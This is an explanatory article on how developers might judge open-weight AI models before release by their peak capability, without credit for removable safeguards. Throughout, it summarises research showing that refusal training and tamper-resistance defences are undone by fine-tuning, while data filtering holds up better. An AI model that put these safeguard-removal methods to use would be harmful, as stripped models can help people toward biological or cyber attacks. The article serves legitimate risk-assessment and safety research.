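# Judging open-weight AI models by peak capability, without credit for safeguards, before release

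## Open weights, dangerous capabilities and release thresholds

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.AI have all published such models. People value them because they can study them, adapt them and run them on private data. However, people with bad intentions can adapt them too, and the developer cannot take back copies that have been downloaded. Any judgement that a model is too dangerous to publish therefore has to come before release. One proposed rule is to judge the model by the most dangerous version that other people could make from the published parameters, giving the developer no credit for safeguards those people could remove.

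### Weights, downloads and hosted models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively simple program that uses them to turn one text into another. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights using an enormous body of text, and nearly everything the model can do afterwards depends on their final values. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time. The result fits in a file of about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so anyone who downloads the file gets the product of that computation for almost nothing.

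The developer of a hosted AI model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software reach the model, and they receive only its answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, from systems a company keeps for internal use to the release of weights, training data and code together. It puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. People often call the models beyond that boundary "open source", but most developers keep back the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their framework, produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, treats the publication of weights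 alone as an open release.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what someone can do with a downloaded copy of a model: train it for another purpose, combine it with other models, alter or remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that operates software tools, and pass the result on to others. None of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

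The most important of these changes is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights so that it behaves differently or does some task better. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and a hospital can use it to improve a model's discharge letters just as a criminal can use it to stop the model from refusing requests.

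### Which safeguards a developer loses

A safeguard, or mitigation, is a measure meant to stop people from misusing a model's capabilities. Developers of hosted models use several at once. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks from its models, sorts safeguards against malicious users by the claim each one supports: that users cannot get harmful help from the model, that the company will catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access are trustworthy.

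Of these safeguards, only refusal training changes the weights. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and that tendency remains when the weights are copied. A filter is separate software that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Monitoring and account bans depend on every request passing through the developer's computers.

| Safeguard | How it works on a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
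|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Stays in the weights, but others can try to train it away |
| Removal of hazardous training data | The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training text | Stays in effect, but others can supply the missing material |
| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks harmful requests and answers | Optional: users can switch the software off |
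| Monitoring | Software and staff look for patterns of misuse | Stops: the developer no longer sees the requests |
| Identity checks, rate limits and account bans | The developer decides who may use the model, and how much | Stop: a downloaded copy needs no account |
| Patches | The developer replaces a faulty version for every user | No longer binding: users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Stops: existing copies go on working |

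Only the first two rows concern the weights. How well those two safeguards withstand a determined person is an empirical question, and the evidence on refusal training in particular is discouraging. The other rows describe control over a service, and a developer that publishes weights gives up that control over every downloaded copy.

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If evaluators had found a comparable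 fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but could not have forced them to.

Filters are a less clear-cut case. A developer can publish a good filter with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing, although they add that anyone who has the model can trivially disable it. Businesses that build honest products on open weights have reasons to keep such protections, and OpenAI tells them that in some settings they will need to add safeguards to match those of its hosted products. But the people the filter is meant to stop will leave it out.

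A licence does not replace safeguards either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the models were allegedly put to military use anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites this allegation as a sign that legal terms give little practical security after release. A licence still offers some protection because it can support a lawsuit against a company that can be identified and located, but it probably would not protect against a terrorist.

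Hosted models are not completely secure. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use it to override a model's safety training without having the weights. But a host that discovers such a problem can close the account, change the filter or end the service.

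### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three areas under its framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. The first two matter most for the release of weights, because the usual worry there is a malicious user.

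These abilities reach open-weight models fairly soon after they appear in closed ones. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models and described the gap as shrinking.

Testers evaluate whether a model has a dangerous capability by giving it tasks that resemble steps toward an attack, since they cannot have it help with a real one. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the process into five stages (forming the initial idea, acquiring the agent, multiplying it, formulating it and releasing it) and asks the model questions about each.

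One of its biology tests, TroubleshootingBench, covers practical laboratory knowledge that textbooks tend to omit. According to OpenAI, scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics wrote out procedures they had personally used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to alter several steps so that a model could not have memorised it. They then wrote three questions for each of the 52 procedures. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model must work out what went wrong and how to correct it. OpenAI also gave the test to 12 other experts with doctorates and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the mark to watch. Every model it tested scored lower, including the best performer, OpenAI's hosted model o3.

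A test of whether a model can help rescue a failed experiment need not involve a weapon. The skill is useful to any biologist, but it matters here because a novice who follows a recipe for a pathogen will probably make mistakes and not know why the result failed. The test is therefore a proxy, and a high score would be evidence of danger but not proof.

A standard cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag challenge, which comes from hacking competitions. Testers typically hide a piece of text, the flag, on a machine running deliberately vulnerable software, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the flag. OpenAI used more than 100 published challenges, ranging from secondary-school to professional level. It also used a cyber range, an imitation of a real network in which the model has to carry out a whole operation, because an attacker who can solve isolated puzzles may still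 fail to combine the steps.

### Capability thresholds and the "High" level

A score means little until someone has set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires a different decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. OpenAI's framework is a useful example because the company has applied it to both hosted and open-weight models.

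The framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the relevant field, which excludes people with no training. The help must go beyond what the same person could have got from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. That fixed date keeps the standard from rising each time a stronger model is released. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

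OpenAI warns in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that people with minimal expertise might recreate biological threats. The company acknowledges that they would still need a laboratory and sensitive materials, but it does not assume those barriers will always hold.

A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attackers, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

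These definitions leave much to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the biology threshold, objects that it is unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, which would be very different models. No test measures the threshold directly. OpenAI calls the 36.4% mark on TroubleshootingBench an indicative threshold, a score fixed beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High. Its internal Safety Advisory Group weighs such signs alongside other evidence, which can include expert testing and laboratory studies, before deciding whether the model has reached High.

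The wording above dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still using the levels that November, when it rated its new model GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" in cybersecurity (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may release a model that crosses the High threshold, but must first put safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Much of the industry has worked this way. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. GPT-6 Cyber went to a small group of vetted customers. In each case, the threshold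 led to a second assessment, of whether the safeguards were good enough for a model that dangerous.

That second inquiry depends on the developer keeping control of the model. A large share of the measures that OpenAI lists as possible protection for a High model involve monitoring requests, banning accounts, verifying identities or widening access gradually, none of which works on a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues found a similar problem when they adapted an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Many of its procedures relied on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor usage or roll back a release. They also observe that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. OpenAI's framework makes some allowance for open weights. Under it, a decision to publish weights can call for a new assessment, and testers should match their methods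 to the access that outsiders will have, including fine-tuning if the weights will be public.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on which version is tested. A model that can troubleshoot a failed virology procedure, but has been trained to refuse such questions, will score badly if testers use the version to be published. With the refusals trained out, the same model will score higher, and further training on biology may raise the score again. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested both the default model and versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm. It concluded that all of them fell below its High threshold, so it did not have to choose between conflicting results. Another developer may find the published version below the threshold and a modified one above it, and would then have to decide which result should count when the weights will be public.

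## What it means to judge a model at its peak and ignore safeguards

A developer following the peak-capability rule judges a model by the higher result. If a modified version scores above the threshold, the developer keeps the weights private, however well the version meant for release behaves. "Peak-capability rule" is a convenient label. People in the field speak of worst-case testing, pre-mitigation evaluation or an "upper envelope" of capability, but these terms don't all mean the same thing, so it helps to write the rule out.

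### The formula

Let *M* be the model whose weights the developer wants to publish. The rule then takes two lines:

Peak(*M*, *B*) = the highest score of any version that an adversary with budget *B* could make from *M*

Release the weights only if Peak(*M*, *B*) + *m* < *T*

- *M* is the exact set of weights that would go public. If a developer trains two models and publishes the weaker one, only the weaker one matters.
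- *B* is the budget of a stated adversary. It covers money and computing power, and also skill, data and time.
- A version is anything the adversary can make from *M* within that budget: a fine-tuned copy, a copy connected to a web browser, or *M* itself with nothing changed.
- The score is the result of a test for one dangerous capability, on a scale where higher means more dangerous.
- *m* is the margin of safety, the distance the developer keeps between the highest score it will accept and the level it thinks dangerous.
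- *T* is the capability threshold, on the same scale as the score.

Developers test biology and cybersecurity separately, so the second line has to hold for each. The peak can't be lower than the released model's score, because the unchanged model counts as a version. A larger budget can raise the peak but can't lower it.

The budget needs an upper limit. An adversary with unlimited money could retrain any set of weights into something dangerous, so the peak would be equally high for every *M*, even a model that can barely write a sentence. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, assumes an adversary who has technical expertise, can gather specialised data and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. That pays for a good deal of further training, but not for building a model of the same level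 from scratch.

The budget should usually match that of the most capable person likely to share an altered model, rather than what a typical criminal could afford. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose money and computing power rival an AI developer's. Someone near the top of that range can remove a model's safeguards and put the altered copy online, where an ordinary user can download it.

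### What the developer built and what others could build

A developer can only estimate Peak(*M*, *B*) from the highest score among the versions its own staff built, and that estimate can be too high or too low.

A developer's estimate of a model's peak capability will be too low if its staff overlooked a technique or ran out of time. It can also become too low later, because the weights stay in circulation and people can apply methods invented after release. The estimate will be too high if the developer has better tools than the adversary. Wallace and colleagues deliberately used OpenAI's own training software and its most effective internal methods to get an upper estimate of what outsiders could do. They note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have.

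A developer can truthfully report that its most dangerous version of a model scored below the threshold, even though an outsider could still make a version that scores above it. The margin *m* exists partly to cover that difference.

### Scoring the strongest version, and refusing credit

The rule commits a developer to scoring the strongest version of a model and to giving no credit for safeguards when deciding whether to release it. A developer can accept either commitment without the other.

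OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, called for judging a model at its peak but gave credit for safeguards. Testers were to measure "pre-mitigation" risk in the model's "worst known case" by testing, without mitigations, both the base model with carefully written prompts and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. They were then to repeat the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy the model only if this post-mitigation risk was medium or below on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. In the framework's hypothetical example, a model rates high for persuasion, staff add safeguards, the rating falls to medium and the company approves the release.

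The 2023 framework defined deployment as the whole spectrum of ways to release a technology, so on its wording, published weights faced the same test as a model offered through a website. OpenAI also wanted testers to look for the worst known case of the safeguarded system. A strict reader could argue that, for published weights, this includes removing the safeguards by fine-tuning, which would make the results with and without safeguards nearly the same, but OpenAI did not say so explicitly.

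The company's current practice has the same structure. Its 2025 framework calls for measuring a model's full capabilities, then judging the likelihood of harm given its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes checking at each stage whether the company's combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access people will have.

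The second commitment appears in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley published in February 2025. The paper says that "some intolerable risk thresholds should not factor in model guardrails", because people could trivially get around virtually all guardrails with jailbreaks or reverse them by fine-tuning. This advice covers only some thresholds, and the paper adds that it reflects the state of the technology at the time. Unlike the peak-capability rule, it is not limited to open-weight models.

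A developer could follow that advice and still not look for the strongest version of its model. It might train out the refusals, give no credit for filters and test the result, without finding out what further training on virology would add.

Work on open weights combines the two commitments. Wallace and colleagues observed that developers had estimated the harm of earlier open-weight releases from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They saw "one key flaw" in this approach, which was that it studied only the version the developer released. Tse and colleagues came closest to the formula in November 2026, when they proposed assessing an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it by fine-tuning, so that the assessment tracks "the upper envelope of what the weights make possible". That is almost Peak(*M*, *B*) with *B* set high, although they also weigh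 factors other than capability before reaching a decision.

"Ignoring safeguards" is a loose description, because the peak score does reflect safeguards that an adversary can't remove. If a safeguard is built so deeply into the weights that nobody with budget *B* can remove it, every version of the model scores lower, and so the peak is lower too. The rule only excludes a further deduction afterwards for protections the adversary could have removed.

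### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer tests a model on troubleshooting biology experiments, with scores from 0 to 100 and a threshold of 45.

| Score | What the testers run | Result | Against the threshold of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-released score | The exact weights to be published, refusals included | 5 | Below |
| Helpful-only score | A version trained not to refuse | 38 | Below |
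| Estimated peak | A version trained not to refuse, trained further on biology and given a web browser | 47 | Above |

The model scores 5 because it declines nearly every question. In a real case, the version of gpt-oss prepared for release scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused to answer. The rise from 5 to 38 comes from knowledge the model already had. The rise from 38 to 47 comes mostly from ability that the extra training and the browser added, and only the score of 47 blocks release.

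That assumes a margin of zero. With a margin of 7 or more, the helpful-only score alone would have been enough to block release. A developer that cannot afford thorough fine-tuning could use a wide margin to make up for some of the missing testing, though it would be guessing how wide to make it.

The same developer might still offer the model as a hosted service. Outsiders could then retrain it only if the company sold fine-tuning. The relevant result would be the post-mitigation score, which measures what people can get out of the complete service, including its filters, monitoring and account bans. The as-released score in the table leaves those safeguards out. OpenAI took this course with a much more capable model, Astra. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the model had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and that OpenAI was preparing stronger safeguards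 for the release.

Marginal risk is a different quantity, the amount a release adds to what an adversary can already get. If someone else's open-weight model already reaches 46 after the same treatment, the new model, at 47, adds one point. A developer that decides by marginal risk might well publish it, but under the peak-capability rule 47 is still too high. OpenAI asked about the two separately in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), first whether adversaries could fine-tune the model to High capability, and then whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

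Raman and colleagues accept marginal risk as a useful measure but object to using it alone. A published open-weight model stays in the baseline for every later release. They call this a slippery slope, because if a model at 46 justifies releasing one at 47, the 47 will then justify a 48. One reply is that withholding the 47 protects hardly anyone once a 46 is freely available. Both points seem right, though the reply is strongest when the existing model has been tested in the same way as the new one. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but did not do the same to the open-weight models they compared it with. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do.

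### Licences, filtered data and very large models

Some of the measures that developers take fit awkwardly under the word "safeguard", and they make a good test of the definition.

A licence that forbids harmful use does not lower a model's peak capability, which depends on what an adversary could make from the weights. The licence may restrain law-abiding companies, but it does not change the weights or reduce anyone's budget.

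Filtered training data is harder to classify. OpenAI's 2023 framework lists redacting training data among its mitigations, so testing a model without mitigations, taken literally, would require the developer to score a model it never trained. The peak-capability rule avoids this because it covers only versions that others could make from *M*. If the developer left dangerous material out, an adversary has to put it back, either by fine-tuning or by giving the model a source where it can look things up. If the budget covers that work, the score rises back to what it would have been without filtering. Otherwise, the filtering has lowered the peak and gets full credit. Experiments on filtered models have begun to measure how much work this takes.

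A model may also be too large for most people to run. Tse and colleagues think that this concentrates the risk from the largest open-weight models among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But only one person has to remove the refusals, since everyone else can copy the result, while running the model takes computing power every time. Size therefore does little to prevent an altered version from spreading, but it limits who can use it, at least until someone with enough processors sells access.

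When *B* is small, then, a model's size can lower its peak. A developer that relies on this should state separate budgets for modifying the model and for running it. It should also expect the protection to weaken as computing gets cheaper. Raman and colleagues advise revisiting thresholds for that reason.

### The case for reporting both scores

Even when peak capability alone decides release, there is a case for testing the safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from both before and after mitigation because either one alone can mislead.

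They define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety mitigations, which refuses nothing. Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, so such a version may never have existed, and the developer then has to make a helpful-only version specially for the tests. A post-mitigation model is one with refusal training, filters or both. Combining the two results gives four cases:

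| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities found | Probably safe to host or to publish | May still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards for its next model |
| Dangerous capabilities found | May be safe to host, with restrictions | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

To show how this works, researchers compared four hosted models. They had no access to versions from before safeguards were added, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 55%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. GPT-4o complied with half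 of them, and the other three models complied with 10 to 15%.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) set the limits at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance in a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. Under those limits, o1 looks suitable for a controlled service, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards, and the other two might be safe even with broader access. They acknowledge that the limits are arbitrary. In the original paper, they also try an 80% accuracy limit, under which all four models pass on capability.

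Bowen and colleagues agree with the peak-capability rule on the release of weights. When tests without mitigations reveal dangerous capabilities, they write, open-weight release is "clearly unsafe", even if the model has strong refusals. They want the second score, which counts safeguards, for other purposes, such as deciding whether to host the model and learning whether a company's safeguards will be good enough for its next one. Both purposes still matter if the weights are withheld. Refusals also do some good in a published model, because many people who download it will never modify it.

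Definitions differ on which unsafeguarded version of a model to test. The choice matters because a model that never refuses is less dangerous than one that someone has also trained on the relevant biology. In the invented example, the pre-mitigation score, as Bowen and colleagues use the term, would most naturally be 38, and the model would pass. They would probably not object to using 47, since they say that a pre-mitigation model should ideally reflect full capability and that results are only a lower bound. But they based their suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe as open-weight models on questions put to the ordinary versions. Under the peak-capability rule, that suggestion would need much more support.

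Bowen and colleagues also answer an objection based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. On this view, one good argument is enough, either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the safeguards control it. They reply that companies should also use the tests to plan for stronger models. The developer of an open-weight model can hardly rely on the second argument anyway, because it depends on control that the developer gives up by releasing the weights.

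They note that when a company makes a helpful-only version of its model for testing, it creates a dangerous file that someone might steal. Peak testing increases this danger because it uses a version trained to be as harmful as possible. They recommend strict security and restricted access. OpenAI did not release the weights of its harmful versions of gpt-oss.

### The argument for the rule

A person can accept the formula as a definition and still think it a bad way to make decisions. The argument for using it depends on five premises:

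1. Safeguards do not last. Once the weights are public, an adversary within the stated budget can remove the ones that matter.
2. A developer can estimate peak capability before release, closely enough to compare it with a threshold.
3. A score above the threshold signals an unacceptable risk of severe harm.
4. Nobody can reverse the release of weights.
5. The benefits of releasing the weights do not outweigh that risk.

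If all five are true, a developer should not publish a model whose peak, plus the margin, reaches the threshold.

The first premise is the reason for refusing to give safeguards credit, and it could become false. If researchers developed safeguards that withstood everything the budget could buy, the formula would not need to change, because the as-released score and the peak would move closer together. But there would be much less reason to insist on the more expensive test.

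The second is about measurement. An estimate that is too low leads a developer to publish a dangerous model, while one that is too high keeps a useful model from people who would have done no harm with it. The first mistake is worse because, under the fourth premise, it is permanent. A developer that waits unnecessarily loses time, which may be a serious loss, but it can still publish the model later.

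The third premise is only as good as the work that went into choosing the threshold. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. A test score measures what a model can do, but an attack also requires a person who wants to carry it out, materials, and a failure by everyone who might have stopped it. Two people could agree that a model scores 47 and disagree by a factor of a hundred about how many deaths to expect from publishing it.

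Many supporters of open models would reject the rule's fifth premise. It is partly a value judgement, and testing the model cannot settle it. Tse and colleagues, following Bengio and colleagues, accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk. However, a developer that withholds the weights can often still preserve some of those benefits by hosting the model or giving vetted researchers access to it, so only the extra benefit of full publication should be weighed against the risk. That extra benefit may still be large, for instance for a hospital that cannot send patient records to another company's servers. Someone who rejects the fifth premise for this reason still needs an estimate of the model's peak capability to know how much risk the benefits have to outweigh.

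## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

A developer has good reason to give safeguards no separate credit only if others can remove them. Researchers have tested this on dozens of models. Refusal training, which most developers rely on, has failed nearly every time, and methods designed to make it last have done little better. The best results have come from models that never learned the hazardous material.

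### Refusal training and modified copies

Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests much more than it changes the information stored in its weights. Someone with the weights can therefore make that information accessible again by training the model a little further. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may unintentionally make it less safe.

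Once someone has removed a model's refusals, many other people can use the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These findings show that modified copies spread and that people use them for serious harm. They are not evidence that modified text models will lead to attacks, because making a biological weapon demands far more of the user than making an image.

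### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared open-weight models before and after removing their safeguards, to measure how much dangerous ability refusals conceal. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

Ideally, they would have asked each model realistic dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one would itself be a security risk. They measured willingness and knowledge separately instead, and multiplied the two:

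effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with safeguards

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. The researchers used an AI model to write 283 such requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related knowledge. Because models rarely refuse these questions, the score mostly reflects what they know.

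On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Removing them did increase compliance with dangerous requests, from typically less than 5% to up to 95%.

The safety gap widened as the models grew, in both families. An example with round numbers shows why. Suppose that two models each comply with 2% of dangerous requests before modification and 95% afterwards, and differ only in what they know:

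| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Effective dangerous capability with safeguards | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Effective dangerous capability without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.51 | 0.79 |

A tester who saw only the results with safeguards would think the two models were about equally harmless. The real results had the same pattern. Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, except for the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more readily from the start.

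The gap widens with model size partly because of how it is measured. If refusals hold every model's score near zero, the gap roughly reflects the model's knowledge, which increases with size. The study still rules out the more hopeful possibility that larger models would be harder to strip of their refusals, since the researchers needed relatively little computation at every size they tried.

Developers cannot assume that removing safeguards will ruin the model. One removal method lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with larger models losing less. Another left quality almost unchanged.

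Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy, and warn that it may be too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than the harmless substitutes. A model can also get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, since each has four options. So the product is not the chance that a model gives someone a working plan for an attack. The finding about refusals is much firmer, but it applies only to models with ordinary safety training, because the study did not test models trained to resist modification.

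### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive further training, or at least make it hard to remove. Ideally, removing it would take an attacker about as many resources as training a new model. Some methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the model's weights so that those attacks fail. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful material. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical question is how much work an attacker has to do.

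Early estimates of how well safeguards survive further training were too optimistic. According to Casper and colleagues, papers proposing defences often reported that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and many failed within dozens. These figures are not directly comparable, because a step is one adjustment of the weights and can use several examples. Still, outside testers broke even methods designed specifically to resist such attacks.

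The people who design a defence usually decide how to test it, and they have tended to train against a narrow class of attacks. An attacker can try others and needs only one that works. Small changes to an attack's settings have been enough to defeat defences that looked durable. Research groups also used different attacks and measures of success, which made their claims hard to compare.

Unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget hazardous knowledge, has had similar problems. Tse and colleagues describe evidence that these techniques hide the knowledge more than they erase it. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back.

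*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test to settle such disputes. It applied nine kinds of modification to each of 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. For each combination of model and modification, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

The researchers counted a result only if the modified model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, an attack could count as a success even if it produced a model that agrees to everything but is useless to a criminal. One version of Qwen3-8B, modified without regard to its other abilities, fell from 59% to 18% on the test.

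The researchers graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters produced similar scores, so size gave no obvious protection.

A defence called TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the same model without the defence. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would download a model that had lost so much ability.

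Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Most defences left the modified models almost as harmful as undefended ones. Two badly damaged the general abilities of the Llama models, which still gave harmful answers after an attack. The researchers also tuned two of the defences against a deliberately weakened attack, which sometimes helped. At best, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but with the same defence on another model it fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82.

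The study is good evidence that current refusals and the defences built around them do not last. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and most of these models were too small to help a serious attacker much. A developer would still have to test the modified model's knowledge of biology or hacking to learn whether it was dangerous.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also leave hazardous documents out of the training text, which reduces the dangerous knowledge anyone could recover from the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this approach by training models from scratch.

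The text went through two stages of filtering. Software first searched each document for terms linked to biological threats, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A small language model then classified each flagged document as one to keep or remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

With this system, the researchers made two filtered versions of the training text. For the stronger filter, they skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. The weaker filter was identical for the main part, but in the final phase the second stage retained many flagged documents, so only 4.96% were removed. Every model, including the unfiltered one used for comparison, had the same design with 6.9 billion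 parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so differences in the results should come from the text.

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of the WMDP benchmark to measure what the models had learned. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, nearly as good as their unfiltered model, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The filtered models showed no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge outside biology, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension.

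The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology. They also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material and is one of the better methods for suppressing knowledge after training.

| Test | Models trained on filtered text | Unfiltered models with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Little hazardous knowledge | Little hazardous knowledge |
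| Fine-tuning on harmless text | The knowledge stayed missing | The protection quickly failed |
| Fine-tuning on biothreat-related text | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | The protection failed much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer | Answered well | Largely failed to use the passage |
| Fine-tuning together with such a passage | Answered well | Answered well |

The longest attacks used about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after training. The result on harmless fine-tuning also means that a company adapting a filtered model for harmless purposes is unlikely to restore the hazardous knowledge by mistake.

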